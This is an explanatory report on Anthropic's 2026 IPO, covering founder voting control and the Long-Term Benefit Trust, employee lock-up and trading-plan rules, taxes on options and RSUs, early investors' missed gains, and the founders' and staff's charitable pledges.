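*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that each founder has one vote inside the Founder LLC, regardless of how many shares they own, so four of the seven can decide how the Class F share votes. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the public vote. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote would split in the same proportion, with about 30.1% for and 20.0% against, so the Class A holders would in effect decide the matter.

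A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted. Selling 1.4% therefore did not reduce the founders' control, and fulfilling the 80% pledge would not reduce it either.

However, control of stockholder votes does not give the founders control of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate Class T share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Class F share counts only in the election of the other directors.

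Shortly before the IPO, the board had seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the LTBT had the right to fill four of them, one of which was vacant, while common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei and preferred investors elected one director. The LTBT's trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

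On paper, the trustees' directors could outvote the founders' directors and replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the LTBT.

The Class F share, which gives the founders their special vote, disappears once the Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. The LTBT's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share disappears.

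## What employees can sell, when, and what tax takes

Among employees, only the co-founders sold stock in the IPO. The other employees had to wait for public trading, and most of their stock is still under the lock-up, which ends in stages. A highly paid Californian pays about half of any gain on options or RSUs in tax.

### The release schedule

In a typical American IPO, the lock-up bars insiders from selling for about 180 days and then ends all at once. Anthropic chose a staggered schedule. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* on the morning of the listing that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. Fore adds that non-founders can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. The share numbers in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) come from the final prospectus.

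| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by staff and directors other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| After later results, roughly every two weeks | The rest, over about a year |

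The 315 million shares in the first release belonged to current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. They were worth $30.6 billion at the first close, more than 15 times what the founders received in the IPO. The number these holders sold is not public, but investors traded 857 million shares that day, so their sales made up at most 37% of the volume.

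Most of the stock in the four releases from December to February likely belongs to outside investors, so these releases probably do little for employees. They include nonvoting Class N shares, which Anthropic says belong mainly to strategic business partners. Fore's account also includes no release for employees between the first day and the annual results.

Anthropic has not set a date for the 35% release, but a newly listed company must file its annual report within 90 days of the end of its financial year. Anthropic's deadline is therefore 31 March 2027, and the release should follow by early April.

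If 315 million shares are 10% of the stock that the staff schedule covers, the schedule covers 3.15 billion shares in total. The 35% release would then be about 1.1 billion shares, roughly two thirds of the 1.7 billion due after the results. Outstanding options and unvested RSUs come to only 2.80 billion, so staff would already have to own at least 350 million ordinary shares, worth $29 billion at the offer price. The $232 billion estimate of their wealth leaves out the ordinary shares they already own.

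The co-founders cannot sell again until about 180 days after the listing, in mid-May 2027. The full schedule runs for about a year, so no holder has to wait longer than that.

The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those Anthropic may issue for options, RSUs and convertible notes. That is nearly 14 times the number sold in the IPO. MarketWatch reasonably warns that so much new supply could push the price down, though the dates are public, so buyers can allow for them in advance, and the price rose well above the offer price within two weeks of the article. Employees still face more of this risk than the founders did in their early cash sale, because other holders can sell before employees can sell most of their stock.

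### Trading plans and the 60-day wait

Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their locked stock on the first day, and most ordinary employees don't have to use pre-arranged trading plans until after the first two selling windows. Reports that employees are free to sell on the first day and reports that they must sell through these plans after a 60-day wait are both right, but for different periods. The clearest account is 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site that draws on reporting by Business Insider and The Information.

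The second window presumably opens after the 2026 results. If so, an employee can sell up to 45% of her stock at times she chooses, and the plan rule governs the other 55%.

The plans take their name from Rule 10b5-1, an American securities regulation. An employee signs one when she has no important inside information. The plan fixes how many shares to sell, when, and at what price, for example 1,000 shares on the first of each month if the price is above $90. After a waiting period, a broker carries out the sales without consulting her. Because she made the decision before she learned anything secret, she has a defence if someone later accuses her of insider trading.

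The law requires ordinary employees to wait at least 30 days between signing a trading plan and their first sale under it, and directors and senior officers at least 90. Anthropic extended the wait to 60 days for many of its staff. If results came out on 10 March and one of them signed a plan that day, she could first sell under it on 9 May. The share price can move a lot in that time. In the first two weeks of trading, it ranged from $73.85 to $123.18.

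Few companies require ordinary staff to sell shares through fixed trading plans. In July 2026, when Anthropic was still considering the requirement, Reuters noted that normally only top executives and some finance and legal staff use such plans. Even for leaders, they are often optional. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged directors and executives to trade solely through them, according to a survey by the law firm Gibson Dunn cited by 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*.

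Anthropic likely had two reasons for the plans. The first is that it wanted to keep sharing information internally after the listing, including in the long talks Dario Amodei gives to the whole staff twice a month. Many employees could therefore know enough to be at risk of insider trading, while few do at most public companies. The second is that the plans spread sales over a longer period, which protects the share price.

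Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown quoted by 董, said that more start-ups with confidential technology were considering such plans for wider groups of staff, but that employees lose the freedom to trade when they wish. In return, a plan can keep selling during the weeks before results, when companies usually bar staff from trading. The rule is a small burden for someone who wanted to sell steadily anyway, but a much larger one for someone who needs cash quickly, for instance to pay a tax bill.

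### Cash from the sales before the IPO

Some employees had cash long before the listing because Anthropic had organised share sales while it was still private. The 2025 buyback was small, with a cap of $2 million per person.

A much larger tender offer, in which outside investors bought the shares, followed in February 2026. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that buyers had $5 billion to $6 billion ready for shares from some current and former staff. The $350 billion valuation matched that of Anthropic's latest funding round, excluding the new money. Investors in May paid $58.90 a share at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies a February price of a little over $21 a share, or somewhat more if Anthropic issued many shares between February and May.

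Employees sold less than the buyers wanted. SightsIn Plus reported that the sale had closed by April at less than $6 billion, and that some investors had been able to spend only a fraction of the money they had set aside. Staff preferred to keep their shares for the coming IPO, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*. OpenAI's employees sold more in a similar sale in October 2025, when over 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of about $11 million each.

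The IPO offer price was more than three times the tender price, so employees who kept their stock gained by waiting. But because employees sold less in the tender than buyers wanted, many reached the IPO with nearly all their wealth still in one company.

Private deals outside these sales were risky. In May 2026 Anthropic publicly warned about unauthorised sales of its stock and named eight firms, as Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026) reported. Some buyers feared their shares had become worthless.

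### How options and RSUs are taxed

Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, says that options, RSUs and shares can look alike but differ in tax and timing. The main difference is when the tax is due.

An RSU is taxed on the day the employee receives the share. The share's full value that day counts as wages, like a cash bonus, whether or not she sells it. If the IPO was the last condition an RSU had to meet, it was taxed at the listing.

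Most options are nonqualified, so the gain counts as wages when the holder exercises. Someone who pays $2.91 for a share worth $83 has $80.09 of wages that day. Unlike an RSU holder, she can delay the tax by waiting to exercise, until the option expires.

At the top rates for 2026, a Californian pays tax on such wages as follows:

| Tax | Top rate on wages |
| --- | --- |
| Federal income tax | 37% |
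| Medicare | 2.35% |
| California income tax | 13.3% |
| California disability insurance | 1.3% |
| Total | about 54% |

The 37% rate starts at about $641,000 of taxable income for a single person, and the 13.3% rate at $1 million, so smaller sales are taxed at somewhat less than 54%. Any rise in the share price after exercise or delivery is a capital gain. If the owner keeps the share for more than a year, the federal rate on that gain drops to 23.8%, but California still charges up to 13.3%, or about 37% in total.

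An employee who moves to a state without an income tax before selling still owes California tax on the part of her option or RSU income that she earned while working in California.

Incentive stock options can turn the whole gain into a capital gain if the holder keeps the shares for at least a year after exercise and two years after the grant. Among options that first become exercisable in a given year, only those on up to $100,000 of stock, valued at the grant date, can qualify. A grant of 100,000 options at $2.91 that vests over four years uses $72,750 of the limit a year, so an early employee's entire grant could qualify.

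Exercising incentive options and keeping the shares can trigger the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that counts the gain at exercise. Its top rates are 28% federally and 7% in California. After technology shares crashed in 2000, some workers owed this tax on stock that had lost nearly all its value.

Both kinds of award can therefore create a tax bill before the owner can sell enough stock to pay it. Suppose an employee receives 10,000 shares from RSUs at $97.17. The shares count as $971,700 in wages, and she owes about $525,000 in tax. If the lock-up lets her sell only 10% of the shares, she can raise $97,170 at that price. If the price then falls to $73.85, she still owes about $525,000, which is now 71% of the shares' value.

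To avoid this, companies commonly keep some of the shares and pay the tax in cash on the employee's behalf, or have a broker sell enough shares to cover it. Only the founders sold shares in Anthropic's IPO, so the offering included no sales to cover staff taxes.

These arrangements often cover only part of the tax bill. American employers usually withhold federal tax at 22% on the first $1 million of bonuses and stock income in a year, and at 37% above that. California's usual withholding rate on stock income is 10.23%. Employees in the top bracket have to pay the difference themselves by the following April at the latest. According to 虎嗅网's account of The Information's reporting, tax adviser Jennifer Kowal said the tax bill after a sale may be the largest expense many Anthropic employees need to worry about.

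### An invented employee with 100,000 options

A hypothetical Anthropic engineer in California has 100,000 vested, nonqualified options with an exercise price of $2.91. She owns no other stock and is already in the top tax bracket. Her options showed a gain of $8.0 million at the offer price and $9.4 million at the first closing price, which Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

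She could sell 10,000 shares, or 10%, on the first day. At $97.17 a share, she would receive $971,700 and pay Anthropic $29,100 to exercise, for a gain of $942,600. She would owe about $509,000 in tax at 54%, leaving her with about $434,000, less than 5% of the $9.4 million.

At the usual withholding rates, her employer deducts about $338,000, so she first receives about $604,000. That is more than the $434,000 she keeps, because she still owes $171,000 in tax. If she spends the full $604,000 on a house deposit, she will need to find the $171,000 by April, possibly before her next chance to sell.

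The value of her other 90,000 options still depends on the share price. The table shows her gain on all 100,000 options at several prices, then her gain on the remaining 90,000, before and after tax at 54%.

| Share price | All 100,000 options | Remaining 90,000 | Remaining 90,000 after tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83.00 (offer price) | $8.0 million | $7.2 million | $3.3 million |
| $97.17 (first close) | $9.4 million | $8.5 million | $3.9 million |
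| $81.91 (close on 24 November) | $7.9 million | $7.1 million | $3.3 million |
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $7.1 million | $6.4 million | $2.9 million |
| $119.68 (early December) | $11.7 million | $10.5 million | $4.8 million |

Her remaining options lost $1.4 million in value before tax between the first close and the close on 24 November, which Novaknown reported as $81.91. The loss was about three times the cash she had taken out.

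After the 2026 results she can sell another 35,000 shares. These would bring her $1.1 million after tax at the lowest price in the table and $1.9 million at the highest. By spring 2027 she could have $1.6 million to $2.3 million in cash from both sales, with 55,000 options left to sell under a trading plan.

Exercising all her options at once would be a mistake. If she had done so at the first close, she would have owed $5.1 million in tax and $291,000 to Anthropic, but could have raised only $971,700 by selling. Leaving the 90,000 options unexercised costs her nothing until she can sell.

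If she had incentive options instead, she could exercise them all and hold the shares long enough to qualify for a lower tax rate, which would save her about $1.4 million on the $8.0 million gain at the offer price. But if she exercised at the first day's closing price, she could owe as much as $3.3 million in alternative minimum tax, and she could again sell only a tenth of the shares. An employee who exercised years earlier, when the gain was small, could have avoided most of that tax.

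Employees seem well aware of the risk. Landon Loveall, a San Francisco wealth manager, described clients from Anthropic who were very confident in the company but worried about swings in the share price and wanted cash soon. Even employees who are optimistic about Anthropic have a reason to sell some stock, because they also depend on the company for their salaries.

Some were interested in exchange funds, according to Israel Slodowitz, who runs one and so has an interest in promoting them. An investor exchanges shares for a stake in a pool of many companies' stock, which spreads the risk and defers capital gains tax. The funds cannot defer the tax on wages from options and RSUs, and investors usually have to stay in for seven years to get the full benefit.

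### Proposition 40

Two weeks before the listing, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on most of a billionaire's wealth, including stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The tax would have applied to the founders but almost none of their employees. When the Associated Press called the result on 9 November, with 83% of votes counted, 53.8% were against it (Inquisitr, 2026, *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects*).

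The measure covered Californians with more than $1 billion as of 1 January 2026, not counting real estate and some retirement assets. Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion in September 2025 and $350 billion in the February tender offer, so a 1.4% stake was worth between $2.6 billion and $4.9 billion at the start of the year. All seven co-founders would have been well over the threshold if they lived in California. Benjamin Mann, the early colleague whose stake is not public, might have been too.

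To reach $1 billion at that time, an ordinary employee would have needed at least 47 million shares, about a fifth of a co-founder's holding. Very few people, if any, can have had that many. The measure would not have taxed the thousands of new millionaires, or even someone with $400 million.

The founders' tax bills would have depended heavily on when the state valued their stock. At the January values, a 5% tax would have been about $130 million to $245 million each. At the offer price, it would have been nearly $1 billion each, more than three times what each founder raised in the IPO. The lock-up would have prevented them from selling more stock to pay it before May.

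Opponents of Prop 40 outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). *California Prop 40 results* (Backus, 2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the group leading the campaign against it. The healthcare workers' union that sponsored the measure says it may try again in 2028. A new version with the same threshold could apply to more Anthropic employees, because 8.4 million shares are worth $1 billion at the early December price.

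## Ian Hogarth and other early backers who gave up the gain

Some early backers gave up their Anthropic shares before the IPO. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, sold his in 2023 to take a government post. The estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold its shares in 2024 to repay customers. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 because they did not want to profit from it.

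### Hogarth's sale

Hogarth co-founded the concert-listings service Songkick and later co-wrote the annual *State of AI* report. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Two months later the British government made him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, including Anthropic's, for dangerous abilities.

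By then he already owned Anthropic shares. The Greek news article *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026) calls him one of the company's first investors, so he probably bought the shares in 2021 or soon after.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, links the sale of his Anthropic shares to his appointment. Hogarth agreed with the department's most senior civil servant not to hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. Under this agreement, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the agreement did not cover it.

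The agreement set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, even if he sold them later. *Ian Hogarth, Hisselerini Satarak 10 Milyon Dolar Kaybetti* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news article, dates the sale to 2023. Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic that September, so a sale at the market price in the autumn could have let Hogarth profit from events during his time in office. The register does not list the number of shares or the sum he received.

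Britain's code of conduct for the boards of public bodies requires members to declare conflicting interests but does not always require members to sell them. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic in 2026. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told a parliamentary committee that officials had applied the same code and let Clifford stay, provided he took no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford resigned as chair four days after his new job became public. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), members of Parliament wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict.

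Recusing himself would have been harder for Hogarth. ARIA funds many kinds of research, but his institute's main work was evaluating the models of companies like Anthropic, so he could hardly have chaired it while avoiding every decision that affected the company.

According to Kornaraki, Hogarth has since said the sale cost him at least $10 million. He argued that a public official who oversees the AI industry should not have a financial interest in its companies. Kalaycı adds that corruption cases from the pandemic influenced Hogarth's decision.

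Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who gave Hogarth the job, became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025). Sunak said he would give his pay from both roles to a charity he had founded with his wife.

### How to calculate a missed gain

A missed gain is what the sold shares would be worth now, minus what the seller received for them:

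missed gain = (shares sold × split ratio × current price) − sale proceeds

The split ratio matters because companies sometimes divide each share into several cheaper ones. After a ten-for-one split, someone who owned 100 shares at $30 owns 1,000 at $3. The holding's total value doesn't change, but anyone who multiplies the old number of shares by the new price will get a tenth of the correct value.

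Ignoring dilution causes the opposite mistake. When a company issues new shares, existing owners keep the same number of shares but own a smaller percentage of the company, so multiplying an old percentage by the current valuation gives too high a figure.

Shaires, an investment company, acquired an indirect interest in Anthropic at the May funding round's price of $58.90 a share and reported a gain of 40.9% at the offer price. Anthropic's valuation rose by 56% between the same two prices, from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion. The extra growth in the valuation came from new shares, which Shaires did not own.

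### The FTX estate's sale

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, put $500 million of the exchange's money into non-voting Anthropic shares in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. The managers of the bankrupt company had to sell its assets.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake in two parts in 2024. The first sale raised $884 million to repay customers (Fortune, 2025), and the second raised $452 million. The total was about $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

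Court filings listed a price of $30 a share for both sales, so the estate sold about 44.5 million shares. Multiplying that number by $83 gives $3.7 billion, but this ignores a stock split. According to the filings, the estate owned 7.84% of Anthropic before the sales. That percentage would be worth $118 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, but this ignores dilution.

The share counts show that Anthropic must have split its stock. If 44.5 million shares were 7.84% of the company, Anthropic had about 570 million shares in early 2024. At the IPO it had 18.14 billion fully diluted shares, 32 times as many. Without a split, the share price would have less than tripled since 2024, even though the company's value rose almost ninetyfold.

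A ten-for-one split fits these numbers best. Stock issued to investors and staff would then account for the rest of the growth in the share count, a little more than threefold. Adjusted for such a split, the 2024 sale price is $3.00 a share, close to the $2.91 average exercise price of staff options.

On that basis, the estate sold the equivalent of 445 million of today's shares and missed a gain of $35.6 billion. The shares would have been worth $37.0 billion at the offer price, consistent with the common estimate of over $30 billion. The stake would have been nearly as large as two co-founders' stakes combined.

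The stakes of investors who kept their shares show how much the others gave up. Menlo and Lightspeed, two venture capital firms, each had a stake worth about $25 billion after the first two days of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Sound Ventures, a firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested about $435 million, and its stake was worth 16 times that sum, according to *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (John, 2026). FTX bought its shares for about $1.12 each in today's terms, so its $500 million would have grown 74-fold had it kept them.

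### What Hogarth's $10 million implies

FTX's two prices also help test Hogarth's estimate. In June 2023, an Anthropic share was probably worth between the $1.12 FTX paid in 2022 and the $3.00 its estate received in 2024. At the offer price, Hogarth therefore missed a gain of $80 to $82 per share.

At the offer price, $10 million corresponds to between 122,000 and 125,000 of today's shares. He would have sold them for between $137,000 and $375,000. If he used the first trading price of $111.50 instead, about 91,000 shares would have been enough. His figure is a minimum, so he may have held more, but $10 million is plausible for a modest personal investment in a young company.

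The missed gain also changes with the share price. The table adds the 20 November close of $88.91, from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), to the prices already given. The last column assumes that Hogarth missed exactly $10 million at the offer price.

| Date (2026) | Share price | FTX estate's missed gain | Hogarth's missed gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $35.6 billion | $10.0 million |
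| 19 November (first close) | $97.17 | $41.9 billion | $11.7 million |
| 20 November (close) | $88.91 | $38.3 billion | $10.7 million |
| 24 November (close) | $81.91 | $35.1 billion | $9.9 million |
| 25 November (low) | $73.85 | $31.6 billion | $8.9 million |
| 2 or 3 December | $119.68 | $52.0 billion | $14.5 million |

### What hindsight leaves out

These calculations assume that the seller would otherwise have kept every share until the IPO, which Hogarth might not have done. If he had sold when the FTX estate did in 2024, he would have received at most about $230,000 more for 122,000 shares than he did in 2023. Nearly all of the $10 million comes from the rise in the share price after the estate's sale.

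He also could not have spent $10 million in November 2026, because British capital gains tax could have taken up to 24% of it and the lock-up would probably still have covered most or all of his shares.

The price he received in 2023 was also fair for the time, because there was a real chance that Anthropic would fail, as most start-ups do, and the buyer took on that risk. Reporters naturally pick out the investor who sold shares in the most successful company. A full account of what the job cost Hogarth would include the other stakes he gave up. Some of those may also have gained value, since the security company Check Point bought Lakera in 2025 and the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in 2026.

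The estate's managers had much less choice than Hogarth, who could have turned down the post and kept his shares. Their duty was to repay customers, who had been unable to withdraw their money since November 2022. Keeping the stake would have meant asking those customers to wait for an IPO that might never come.

The sale still cost the estate $35.6 billion in missed gains, more than twice the $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion it expected to have for all its creditors. Those gains went to the buyers. The largest buyer, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, paid about $500 million for shares that would have been worth $13.8 billion at the offer price.

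### Moskovitz's transfer

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. He told The New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," for an article on the day of the listing, which Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

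A spokesman for the couple said they had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars by the IPO, but the formula cannot be applied to it because the article gives no share count.

Moskovitz asked AI companies to slow down but said nothing about when Anthropic should list its shares, so his statement does not support the claim that he tried to delay the IPO. A slowdown and a delayed IPO are related, since the IPO gave Anthropic more than $80 billion to spend, but a company can postpone a listing without slowing its research.

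Hogarth's buyer got the later gain, but if Moskovitz's nonprofit kept the shares he transferred, it has the gain and can spend it on its own aims. Moskovitz is the largest funder of nonprofits that work on AI safety, so the money may well support causes he already favours. He gave up the chance to spend it on himself, which is a real sacrifice, though a smaller one for a man who was already a billionaire from Facebook. The transfer is also firmer than the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity, which *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) describes as revocable.

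Moskovitz's money had helped Anthropic get started, and giving away the shares four years later could not undo that. Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose work on digital money preceded Bitcoin, instead turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in work he thought would make a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning the stock would bias him in the company's favour.

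## Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock. About half of the staff have also pledged shares, and the company adds more shares to those gifts. Forbes put each founder's fortune at $19.9 billion at the offer price, which made the founders' pledge worth about $111 billion. They still own nearly all of the stock they promised.

### The founders' 80% pledge

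On 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, that all the co-founders had pledged to give away "80% of our wealth". 虎嗅网 dates the pledge to the company's founding. Anthropic repeated it in narrower terms in its October IPO filing. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that each founder pledges "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropy.

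The narrower wording excludes a founder's other assets, possibly including the $280 million in cash that each raised in the IPO, but this matters little next to a $20 billion stake. The lack of a deadline matters more. A founder could sell half of their stock over ten years, then give away 80% of the rest and still say they had kept the pledge, though charities would get only 40% of the original stake.

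The founders could change their minds. The filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Sataua lists charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds as possible routes.

The only transfer of known size is the 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei has put into donor-advised funds, about 2% of what he has promised. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. His reported remarks included no amount.

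Larger gifts probably have to wait until the founders' lock-up starts to ease in May 2027. Lock-ups often allow a gift if the recipient accepts the same restriction, so a founder might be able to give shares sooner, but the charity could not sell them until the restriction eased.

The founders' pledge is still 80% of their wealth, but it is now worth several times as much. When Fortune (2026) covered the essay in January, Forbes put each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. Sataua calculated $79.4 billion in October. Pollard's figure was $112 billion at the offer price, slightly above $111 billion, probably because it includes the shares the founders sold in the IPO. At the early December price of $119.68, 80% of their remaining shares was worth about $159 billion.

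### Donation matching

When employees pledge stock to charity, Anthropic contributes much more than most corporate matching schemes do. It adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge, according to the plan documents that Canelakes cites. 虎嗅网 mentions only the one-for-one rate.

Anthropic's job advertisements in 2022 offered three-for-one matching on up to half of an employee's equity grant. People who joined from 2025 reportedly get one-for-one matching on up to a quarter, while earlier staff who pledged under the old terms keep those terms. The table applies both sets of terms to two hypothetical employees who each own 100,000 shares, worth $83 each, and pledge as much as the match allows.

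| | Joined in 2022 | Joined in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares pledged | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Value to charity | $16.6 million | $4.2 million |
| Value the employee keeps | $4.2 million | $6.2 million |

The earlier employee donates twice as much stock as the later one, but her charities receive four times as much. Anthropic's contribution to those charities is worth more than her entire stock grant.

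Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock, Pollard reports. These shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no general voting rights. They usually convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic, so a charity can sell them at the market price once any lock-up ends.

Many employees give through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. The employee transfers shares to the provider, which is itself a charity or works with one, and later recommends grants. She can usually deduct the gift from her taxable income, within yearly limits, and nobody pays capital gains tax when the fund sells the shares. An employee with options normally has to exercise them before she can give the shares, and the deduction may offset only part of the wage tax due on exercise.

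Participation is harder to judge than the terms because Anthropic's figure of "about half" of staff counts people, so someone who pledged 1% of her stock counts as much as someone who pledged 50%. Canelakes reports a more informative TechCrunch estimate of the amounts, which put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, at $95 a share. At that price, the employees pledged roughly 240 million shares, about 8% of the 3.15 billion that staff seem to hold in shares and awards.

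The estimated average match of 2.3 shares for each share pledged means that about two thirds of the pledged stock gets the three-for-one rate. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so a small group of early staff has probably made most of the pledges by value.

Other shareholders bear the cost of the match because the new shares reduce their percentage of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving. By TechCrunch's figures, the matching shares would make up about 3% of fully diluted shares.

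### The size of all the promises

TechCrunch valued Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion, based on a share price of $95 and excluding the founders' pledge. More than half of that total is the Public Benefit Fund, which belongs to the company, not to any individual. Anthropic has said the fund may support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, but has set no timetable.

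The table values each commitment at three share prices, using TechCrunch's estimates for the staff pledges and the match.

| Commitment | Shares | At $73.85 (November low) | At $83 (offer price) | At $119.68 (early December) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' 80% pledge | 1.33 billion | $98 billion | $110 billion | $159 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $63 billion | $70 billion | $101 billion |
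| Match on staff pledges | about 560 million | $41 billion | $46 billion | $67 billion |
| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $18 billion | $20 billion | $29 billion |

At the offer price, the total is about $247 billion, or 40% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025.

Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition becomes possible near $124.50 a share. The early December high of $123.18 was about 1% below that.

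### Giving away shares but keeping the votes

Dario Amodei votes shares that two charities own. Anthropic attached the contracts for this arrangement to its October filing, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as two irrevocable proxies. This means the charities cannot simply withdraw his right to vote their shares. The charities are probably the sponsors of his donor-advised funds, since a sponsor legally owns the shares in its accounts.

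The charities get the full economic value of the stock but no say in how Anthropic runs its business. If one of them thought the company was acting recklessly, it could sell its shares but could not vote them against Amodei. These proxies normally end when the charity sells to an outside buyer.

The votes on 4.6 million shares are trivial in a company with more than 13 billion shares. If all seven founders met their pledges on the same terms, they would keep the votes on about 1.33 billion donated shares, or roughly 5% of the general stockholder vote. That would change little, because the founders' joint company already has 50.1% of that vote through its Class F share.

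Anthropic warns investors that as the founders sell or donate stock, their economic interest may shrink while their voting control stays the same, according to 虎嗅网's account of the prospectus. The company says this could put the founders in conflict with other shareholders.

An investor may worry that founders with less money at stake will care less about the share price, while someone who fears that profit will override safety may see this as an advantage. The 80% pledge fits poorly with Amodei's own advice because it covers only wealth. In the January essay, as Fore quotes it, he wrote that leaders of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The Long-Term Benefit Trust does, however, put some limit on the founders' power.

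### Amodei's warning about concentrated wealth

Amodei presented the pledge as part of a response to inequality. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and compared the AI boom with the Gilded Age, a period of rapid industrial growth in the late 19th century when a few Americans became enormously rich. John D. Rockefeller's oil fortune reached about 2% of the country's annual output, or roughly $600 billion in today's economy. Elon Musk had already passed that mark in January, with nearly $700 billion. Amodei argued that most of AI's economic effect was still to come.

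Dario Amodei thought wealthy people had a duty to help. The belief that philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless is common in the technology industry, and NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reported that he called it "cynical and nihilistic". He cited as counterexamples the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, which he credited with saving tens of millions of lives. Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) found the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

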